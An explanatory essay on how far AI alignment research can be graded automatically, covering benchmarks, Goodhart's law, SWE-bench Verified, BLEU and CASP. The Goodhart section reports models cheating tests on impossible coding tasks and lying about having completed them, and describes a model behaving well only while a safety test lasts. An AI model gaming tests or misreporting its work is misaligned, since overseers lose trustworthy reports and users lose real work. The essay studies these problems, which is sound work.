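# Which AI alignment problems can be graded automatically

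## What makes a research task gradable

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A capable system can still fail at this, for example by flattering a user who needed correction or claiming to have finished a job it gave up on. Researchers worry most about a future system that behaves well under observation while pursuing some other aim. Some researchers try to make models hard to trick, some look inside neural networks for the computations behind an answer, and others work on theory, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal.

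A research task is gradable if a fixed procedure can score its outcome, so that no expert has to judge each new result. For example, a procedure can measure the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. A theory of machine goals has no such score, so experts have to read it and debate its merits.

The difference has become pressing because AI agents, language models that work through long tasks by themselves, now do well on tasks that come with a score. Such tasks suit hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. *Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, points out that these tasks also make good training environments, so models get the most practice on them. It supports this with the anecdotal observation that models seem to do worse where people grade by hand. Ryan Greenblatt reports the same impression in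 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), and finds that AIs barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can check. Agents already do alignment research. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of the research code there, and in 2026 Anthropic set agents to raise an alignment score on their own. If the pattern holds, alignment problems with a good score could advance quickly while the others wait for people to judge the work.

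### Benchmarks and graders

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt gives the classic recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders use the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set. Statisticians would hold out the test set so that nobody uses it while developing a method, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

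The grader is whatever procedure gives the score. It can be a simple rule, such as passing a program if it returns the right output for ten given inputs. It can compare an answer with a known one, as in MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, it can be a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can also be a judge model, a language model that, for example, reads a conversation and rates from 1 to 10 how much the chatbot flattered the user.

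A judge model is the most flexible of these and the least secure, because its rating is not ground truth. Ground truth is a correct answer fixed independently of the system or method under test, like the answer key to an exam. Hardt notes that judge models are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a few human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. A judge can therefore make a limited amount of ground truth go further, but it cannot replace ground truth when evaluating the strongest new models.

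Most scores are also proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the property people care about, called the target. For example, a flattery rating might be a proxy for candour. A grader can be fast and perfectly consistent even when its score has little to do with the target.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

Leike drew a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in a 2024 essay. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them; proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are examples. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and so, in their account, is naming the objects in a picture, since nobody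 can write down exactly what makes something a bus. (On some fuzzy tasks human judgement is also systematically wrong, which is a worse problem.)

A fuzzy task can still be gradable. For ImageNet, the image collection behind the deep learning advances of the 2010s, people used their judgement once to label the pictures, and a computer could then grade any number of models against those labels. Conversely, Bowkis and colleagues describe automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour in another model, as work that looks crisp but requires many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

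The distinction between crisp and fuzzy applies to single tasks, while Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts whole domains into three kinds by how people evaluate the work in them.

In "number go up" domains, progress is judged mainly by whether a precise quantity improved. The standard example is a language model's error in predicting the next piece of internet text. Some alignment problems also work this way, such as reducing sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can measure the rate of sycophancy, change the training, and measure again.

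In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts next. Carlsmith puts biology, physics, mathematics and much of alignment research in this category. One of his examples is the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become broadly misaligned. Researchers can't explain this with a single number, but they can test each explanation's predictions with further experiments. These take hours or days on a computer, while a biologist might wait months for results.

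Conceptual research is work that can't be checked by experiment or formal proof when someone must evaluate it, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, and in alignment he includes attempts to formalise the notion of agency. The category depends on how the work can be checked, not on how it was produced. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. Work can also change category. Several ideas about deceptive models began as pure argument, but researchers could test them experimentally once models were good enough.

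Carlsmith bases his worry about the conceptual part on history. The sciences have made clear progress with wide agreement among experts, but they seem weaker where experiments are hard to do, as in economics. Philosophy and politics show persistent disagreement. He still expects that automated empirical research could help with the conceptual kind. He describes the scheme as highly simplified, and it leaves open whether the number to be raised in a domain is a good one, which matters a great deal for grading.

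### Five questions and three verdicts

Five questions help to decide whether a score is worth improving.

1. Is there ground truth independent of the system or method under test? Without it, a grader can only report agreement, with a judge model or with human taste.
2. Is grading cheap and automatic? An agent that tries a thousand variants overnight needs a thousand grades by morning.
3. Does the score track the target? A refusal rate, for instance, also goes up when a chatbot refuses harmless requests.
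4. Does it still track the target under hard optimisation? A score can be a fair guide to models that nobody trained to raise it, and a poor guide to models that somebody did.
5. Can researchers run the test safely? Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), describes a trade-off here: the most direct test of a drug is to give it to a patient, and the petri dish is safer and less informative.

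An area of research has a *credible metric* if the answer to all five questions is yes, at least for the amount of optimisation people now apply. It has a *partial metric* if a score exists and tracks the target under some conditions, but at least one answer is no. For example, ground truth may exist only for artificial cases, or the score may stop tracking the target once someone trains against it. An area has *no metric yet* if specialists would not accept any existing score as even a rough stand-in for the target. These verdicts are about measurement, not progress, so an area can have a credible metric on which every known method does badly.

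### Validity and Goodhart's law

Validity is how closely a score tracks what it is meant to measure. The usual way to check it is to compare the score with the true value in cases where a slower, more expensive method has established it. A score that passes this check may still lose its validity once people start to optimise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

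*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. It considers someone who cannot see the true goal, *G*, and so keeps only the options for which a metric, *M*, exceeds some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of plain noise. Let *M* = *G* + error, where the error is random. Options with a very high *M* will tend to have a high *G* and also a lucky error, so the true value will on average fall short of the score. If *G* and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected value of *G* for an option that scores *m* is

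*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(error)).

When true quality and test noise have equal variances, half of a high score's lead over the average is luck. If a lab trains a hundred versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that scores best on a short honesty test, that version's score will overstate its honesty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because the overstatement never goes away, but anyone who knows how noisy the test is can predict it. The lab can then measure it with a second test on fresh questions.

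Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds. Sometimes the metric was a simplification that worked only over the range people had observed. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point. The measurement may fail there, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, or the underlying process may differ, as when wind speed stops rising with height in the usual way above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An example in alignment is a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate an answer. A chatbot trained hard against it drifts towards answers unlike any that a person ever rated. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

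In causal Goodhart, acting on the metric breaks the link that made it informative. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises scores on two tests and makes each a worse guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports experiments on training against reward models, gives an example from alignment. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

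Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. In the familiar example, a bounty on cobras in colonial India supposedly led people to breed them. The alignment counterpart would be a model that recognises a safety test and behaves well only while the test lasts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might break down once models became capable enough, which has begun to happen. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from April 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29 percent of samples. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because impossible tasks invite cheating, but they show that current models will try to fool the grader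 when they cannot succeed honestly.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some merit. In the simple normal case above, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, only less good than it looks, whereas the other mechanisms can make things worse than not optimising at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction precise. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a metric is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and it proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how common very large errors are, with long tails being the dangerous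 case. For an alignment score, this suggests checking how often the grader is wildly wrong, since hard optimisation will tend to find those cases and a low average error does not rule them out.

Benchmarks do not always decay, though. Hardt points out that ImageNet kept supporting real improvements through nearly a decade of fierce competition between companies. Model rankings carried over to other datasets, even though the accuracy figures did not. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. A benchmark can therefore show which of two methods is better, as hill-climbing requires, even if it is wrong about how good each one is.

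### How a good benchmark expires

Hardt thinks language models have weakened this protection because they train on large parts of the internet and nobody can be sure which test questions they have already seen. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI coding ability, is an example of what can happen as a result.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, which it has to fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the original code and passes once the fault is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. A problem counts as solved only if all the tests pass. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers per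 problem, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The benchmark was careful work for automatic grading, with a human repair as ground truth for every problem, and for more than a year it was a strong signal of progress.

By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of its problems are flawed. The best result had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Others checked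 for repairs to faults that the description left out. The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 percent, only about three points above the best result.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over 15 turns per problem, about what they remembered. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it had recalled the name of a setting needed to pass the tests from a project's release notes. This is close to causal Goodhart, though nobody need have intended it, because training on the answers raises the score without requiring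 more skill. The flawed tests made the problem worse, since remembering the answers was the surest way to pass them.

OpenAI's audit found tests that reject good work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It paid four active maintainers of three of the projects to review repairs written by five AI models, along with the original human repairs, and found that maintainers would reject many repairs that pass the tests. The exact share is uncertain because the review covered only 95 of the 500 problems. Still, the review checks validity more directly than OpenAI's audit, because a maintainer's acceptance is much closer to what users of a coding model want.

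Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. It had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty, and it had tried to prevent cheating, for instance by deleting later project history so that a model could not look up the human fix. This could not prevent a model from using what it remembered from training. OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found less contamination. It also points to GDPval, for which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive, and the grading is not automatic.

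## Machine translation and the BLEU score

Translation has no single right answer. Koehn (2011) illustrates this with ten different translations of one Chinese sentence, and adds that the translators would produce still more if they saw it again the next day. Nobody can therefore mark a machine's output against an answer key, and for decades researchers had to ask people to judge it. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, describes one of the earliest and best-known attempts, the ALPAC report of 1966. Eighteen English speakers who knew only English and 18 who read scientific Russian well rated three human and three machine translations, separately for intelligibility and for how much of the original information survived. Later evaluations used coarser scales, because people cannot reliably tell nine or ten levels of quality apart. Way calls human evaluation slow, expensive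 and inconsistent, and developers who change a system every day cannot repeat it after each change.

### The common task method

The solution came from the people who funded the research. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) is a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication counts. It describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded AI until the 1980s through large grants to a few elite laboratories, with no agreed way to measure the results. Some programme managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work, so they watched how nervous the speakers looked at project meetings. By the late 1980s AI had not delivered what had been promised, and much of the funding had gone.

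In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed funding speech recognition research through a competition. The grant would go to the researchers whose program was most accurate on recordings it had never processed before, and everyone would have to share their methods. This combination of shared data, a held-out test and an automatic score became known as the common task method, or common task framework. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled whether they were right. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won clearly.

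Shared data had already proved useful on a smaller scale. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a collection of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits that researchers at Bell Labs made around 1960 and later mailed to anyone who asked. One published method for reading handwriting had a reported accuracy of 78.4 percent, but its accuracy on the Bell Labs characters was 19.6 percent.

Koch and Peterson credit the common task method with letting AI researchers make progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Any approach that scored well deserved attention, newcomers could see what to work on, and funders could see what they were getting. But outsiders chose the problems, and predictive accuracy gradually displaced other scientific values, such as explanation, simplicity and learning from little data. For instance, machine learning papers once plotted accuracy against the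 number of training examples, which rewarded methods that needed few, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks are only partly responsible for these changes. Several families of methods flourished side by side in the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already well established. The field narrowed only after 2012, when large datasets and fast chips gave neural networks an advantage that other methods couldn't match. Koch and Peterson also think no one can answer whether a field organised this way produces better or worse knowledge overall.

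### How BLEU works

Speech recognition suits the common task method because a recording has one correct transcript. Translation needed a different kind of score because a sentence can have many correct translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", which compares a machine's output with one or more human translations, called references. The US standards institute NIST built a scoring tool on the same idea, and according to Doddington (2002) the tool became the primary measure for TIDES, DARPA's translation programme.

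BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of n-grams in the machine's output that also occur in a reference. Repeating a word does not help, because an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in a single reference. The score is

BLEU = BP × exp(*w*₁ log *p*₁ + *w*₂ log *p*₂ + *w*₃ log *p*₃ + *w*₄ log *p*₄),

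where each weight *w*ₙ is normally 1/4, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by giving only the few words it was sure of. If *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r* and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, so an output half as long as the reference keeps only 37 percent of its score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

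Suppose the reference translation is "the minister said on Monday that the talks had failed". One system gives "the minister said on Monday that the talks had not failed", which adds only one word to the reference but reverses its meaning. Another gives "on Monday the minister announced that the talks had collapsed", which is a good translation.

| | "… had not failed" | "… had collapsed" |
|---|---|---|
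| Single words matched | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 7 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The wrong translation scores more than twice as high as the right one. The comparison is a little unfair, since Papineni and his colleagues designed BLEU for whole documents, where scoring errors on single sentences should partly cancel out. They reported that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems in the same order as human judges did, and that its scores separated human translations from machine ones. For the next two decades, researchers tested how far that agreement extended.

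### How well BLEU tracked quality

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) was the first thorough critique of BLEU. BLEU has no rule about the order in which matching fragments appear, so anyone can cut a translation between two neighbouring words wherever that pair doesn't appear in a reference, then shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. One 18-word example can be rearranged in at least 40,320 ways, most of them gibberish. For some sentences from a leading system of the time, the number exceeded 10⁷³.

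Real systems might never produce such gibberish, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked at NIST's 2005 contest, in which two judges had scored every sentence for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it conveyed. The Arabic-to-English entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. One of its sentences had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling", and neither earned any credit under BLEU. BLEU explained only 14 percent of the variation in adequacy across all seven entries (*R*² = 0.14), but 87 percent without the misjudged entry. English speakers who did not know Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data.

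Callison-Burch and colleagues tested whether BLEU also misjudged fully automatic systems. They compared Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one on a whole French–English collection of European Parliament proceedings and the other on 1/64 of it, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. The reference translations came from the same proceedings the statistical systems had trained on, so those systems had probably learnt the wording that BLEU would reward. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, but not for comparing radically different approaches.

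Later work showed that even similar systems could be hard to separate. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has long checked automatic metrics against human ratings, and by 2019 the correlations were generally above 0.8. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that part of this agreement came from a few very bad systems, since almost any metric gives a terrible translation a low score. When two outliers were removed from the 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for one metric that used no reference translation fell from 0.92 to about zero.

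Researchers mostly use BLEU to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. Human raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs where one system had a statistically significant BLEU lead of up to three points. When the lead was three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. People also judged one system better in half of the pairs that BLEU could not separate. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points, and a gain of that size matched a real improvement only about half the time.

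### The reference and the rater

The human reference translations caused part of the problem. Translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces a style called translationese. A system that writes more naturally therefore shares fewer n-grams with the reference. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested this by asking linguists to paraphrase the 2019 English-to-German references as much as they could without changing the meaning.

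Human raters scored three English-to-German systems out of 100. The first, trained only on pairs of translated sentences, got 84.5. The second, which added a model that rewrote its output to sound more natural, got 86.1. The third, which used back-translation to create extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary German text into English, got 87.8. With the standard reference, their BLEU scores were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which put the worst system first. With a paraphrased reference, the scores dropped to 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9 but matched the human ranking. Against a standard reference, the four-word sequence that the contest's winning system matched most often was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. Against the paraphrases, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Most researchers had assumed that giving BLEU several references at once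 would help, but it did not, because ordinary references share the same bias.

The human ratings had problems too. For its 2020 contest, WMT used crowd workers to rate translations into English, and a mixture of researchers and translators to rate those out of English. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators reassess the top entries using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translators read each segment in the context of its document and labelled every error in it, rather than giving an overall mark. The penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse and 0.1 for a small punctuation error. Each language pair had a pool of six translators, three of whom annotated each segment.

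In Chinese to English, the crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries, but the MQM scores put it ahead of every machine. An entry that the crowd had ranked second fell to ninth of ten. Claims that machine translation had reached human parity had relied on evaluations like the crowd's. Most automatic metrics also agreed better with the experts than WMT's own human ratings did, so some of the mistakes that Mathur and colleagues counted against BLEU may have been the raters' mistakes.

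But the experts often disagree with each other, so their scores are not ground truth of the kind a proof checker provides. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. This was significantly better than agreement under other rating methods, and WMT's metrics tasks came to use MQM as their gold standard.

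### Learned metrics and tuning to the score

Researchers soon tried to replace BLEU. METEOR, from 2005, accepts synonyms, and chrF, from 2015, compares sequences of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score less. From about 2019 the strongest metrics used neural language models. YiSi-1, for example, represents the words of the output and the reference as vectors to measure how close their meanings are. Others, such as ESIM, are neural networks trained to score translations, and COMET's training data included MQM labels. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, metrics built on neural language models could outperform crowd workers. By 2023 researchers were also using large language models as judges, prompting them to list major and minor errors as an MQM annotator would.

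BLEU also shows what can happen when developers optimise directly for a score. From 2003 they could use minimum error rate training, which adjusts the weights on a statistical system's components to get the best score on a development set. Most of the six statistical entries in NIST's 2005 contest had been tuned this way using BLEU, and BLEU still explained 87 percent of the variation in adequacy among the six. Six systems are few, and adjusting some weights is a weak form of optimisation compared with training a whole network. Still, BLEU remained a good guide to adequacy among these systems, though it failed on an entry of a different type.

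Tuning exposed weaknesses in other metrics too. Way reports experiments from 2009 with Translation Edit Rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. TER gives better scores to short outputs, so systems tuned on it tended to become too terse, while METEOR gave better scores to long ones. Tuning on BLEU did not guarantee the best BLEU score on new text. When the experimenters corrected a flaw in METEOR's penalty for fragmented matches, systems tuned on it scored better on BLEU, TER and METEOR. Agreement between several metrics is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the one used for tuning, but it is not conclusive. Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics and found that more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five.

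Learned metrics recognise paraphrases that BLEU misses, but they may overrate a system's output if developers optimise the system hard against them, as can happen with a chatbot's reward model. Such errors are harder to notice in neural translation because, as Way warns, the output can be a perfect sentence in the target language without being a translation of the original at all.

### What the score cost and what it bought

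Better metrics did little to change everyday practice. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems, published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU scores. In 74.3 percent, BLEU was used with no other metric and no human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1 percent in 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in that decade, but 89 percent of these never appeared in the conferences' translation papers except the ones that introduced them. BLEU persisted partly because researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. Reviewers could also insist on it, and in 2017 one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only METEOR.

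Even BLEU scores were less comparable across papers than they seemed. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, although BLEU depends on how the text is prepared. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one Chinese-to-English system's output from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only the punctuation and the way a program splits the text into words. That gain was larger than most papers claimed. In another test, they replaced a single sentence of a Japanese-to-English output with one word repeated 10,000 times, and the score dropped by 6.8 points. Significance tests guard against score differences caused by a few unusual sentences, but fewer and fewer papers used them after 2016.

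So researchers largely stopped asking people whether translations were good. They also neglected meaning that extends beyond a sentence. BLEU compares sequences of at most four words and ignores the source text, so a pronoun that refers to the wrong person three sentences later lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does. Human evaluation often missed such errors too, because raters commonly saw sentences in isolation.

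Despite these losses, machine translation improved very quickly. Once a reference translation exists, BLEU takes almost no time or money to run, and developers used it to choose designs, settings and training data faster than they could have with any panel of human judges. Users benefited from the improvement, and by May 2016 Google was translating about 143 billion words a day, roughly twice as many as four years earlier.

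BLEU was a partial metric by the five questions that decide whether a score is worth improving. It was inexpensive to run, safe to test and based on human translations made independently of any system, but it tracked quality only among similar systems, and less well when their scores were close. Researchers could discover these limits because bilingual readers can judge a translation, and WMT and NIST kept asking people to do so. Human judgement does not provide this check on an alignment score if people are systematically wrong about the behaviour it measures.

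### The delay of neural translation

The most serious charge against BLEU is that it held back neural translation, which eventually became the dominant approach. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Forcada and Ñeco had described a neural approach by 1997, while statistical systems went on to dominate until about 2014. They argue that the comparison is unfair to a new approach, because before anyone takes it seriously it must match the scores of rivals with years of refined settings, software and training recipes. They claim only that benchmarks can delay such a shift or make it harder, not that benchmarks prevented this one, and they accept that computing power, data and training methods had to mature first.

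The dates better support a lack of computing power and data as the explanation. BLEU did not exist until 2002, so it cannot explain the first five years. Neural networks were also out of favour in the late 1990s and early 2000s in fields that did not use BLEU. Koch and Peterson attribute this to slow processors and to training that took much trial and error. Researchers first showed in 2007 that graphics chips could speed up training enormously. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had nearly the same design as one from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Neural translation became competitive two years later, and its BLEU scores reflected that success.

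An early neural system that human judges preferred but BLEU ranked low, as happened with Systran, would be better evidence that BLEU delayed neural translation. Lotfi and colleagues offer no such case. BLEU may have drawn people and money away from neural translation, but limited hardware and data probably explain most of why it took so long.

The stronger case against BLEU is that it may have led researchers to discard smaller ideas that worked. Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed to attempts to add grammar or to identify the intended sense of ambiguous words, which had failed to raise the score but perhaps deserved re-evaluation by human judges. Fourteen years later, Freitag and colleagues found that scoring against standard references penalised techniques known to improve translations, and they asked whether researchers had discarded other good methods for the same reason. Nobody knows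 how many, because researchers rarely ran human evaluations of methods that did not raise BLEU.

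## Protein structure prediction and the CASP contests

Most proteins fold into a single shape that is the same whoever examines it, whereas a sentence can have many good translations. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell links together in an order given by its genes. The chain folds up in water, and what the protein can do depends on its shape. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, can fold by itself in salty water. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Protein folds vs. protein folding* that this meant the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the structure, although some larger proteins get stuck and need helper molecules.

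Researchers call the question of how this happens the protein folding problem. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, follows the biophysicist Ken Dill in dividing it into three parts: what structure a given sequence folds into, what path the chain takes to get there so quickly, and why the forces between its atoms favour that structure over all others. Someone could answer the first part without the other two, for instance by noticing that similar sequences tend to have similar structures. The CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) contests set out to grade the first part.

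### How the contests work

CASP is a held-out test that uses unpublished protein structures. Every two years since 1994, laboratories that have determined a structure, or are about to, have given the organisers the protein's amino acid sequence. The organisers release the sequence, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the assessors don't know which group made each prediction. In 2020, for example, they knew one entrant only as group 427.

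The laboratories must keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions have been submitted. The CASP (2026) rules also bar assessors from competing in the parts they judge. Competitors can still have a role in the organisation, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team at Google DeepMind, sits on the scientific advisory board.

Once an experimental structure exists, a computer can score any number of predictions against it, but determining the structure can take months or years. CASP does not have to do this work because laboratories determine the structures for their own reasons. They supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds. Between contests, developers can practise on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held almost 200,000 experimental structures by 2022.

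### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, the "global distance test total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. It then works out the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and takes the average:

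GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

If 40 percent of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and 95 percent within 8, the score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75. A perfect prediction scores 100.

The more obvious measure is the root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. A few large errors can dominate it. For example, a model of a 100-amino-acid protein might place 90 amino acids perfectly but put the other ten, a loose tail, 30 ångströms from their correct positions. When the model is aligned with the real structure on the 90 correct amino acids, its root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 ångströms. A second model that misplaces every amino acid by 5 ångströms has a deviation of only 5, so it scores better even though it places none of them correctly. GDT_TS gives the first model 90 and the second 25.

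GDT_TS checks only one atom per amino acid and ignores the side chains, whose positions matter a great deal in drug design. It also distinguishes poorly between highly accurate predictions, because an atom 0.9 ångströms out of place counts as much as one in exactly the right position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version for finer comparisons, with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms.

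### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

The hardest targets used to be proteins with no known relative whose structure could serve as a template. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) reports that the average score on such targets rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, as deep learning came into use. At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1. Its median score was 92.4, within the range of experimental structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* adds that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the second-best models scored below 60.

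AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on the Protein Data Bank. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so these correlations give clues about which parts of the chain lie close together.

The results were so good that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said group 427 (AlphaFold 2) was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". In response, a laboratory with X-ray data on a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism entered the receptor as an additional target. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next-best groups scored about 55.

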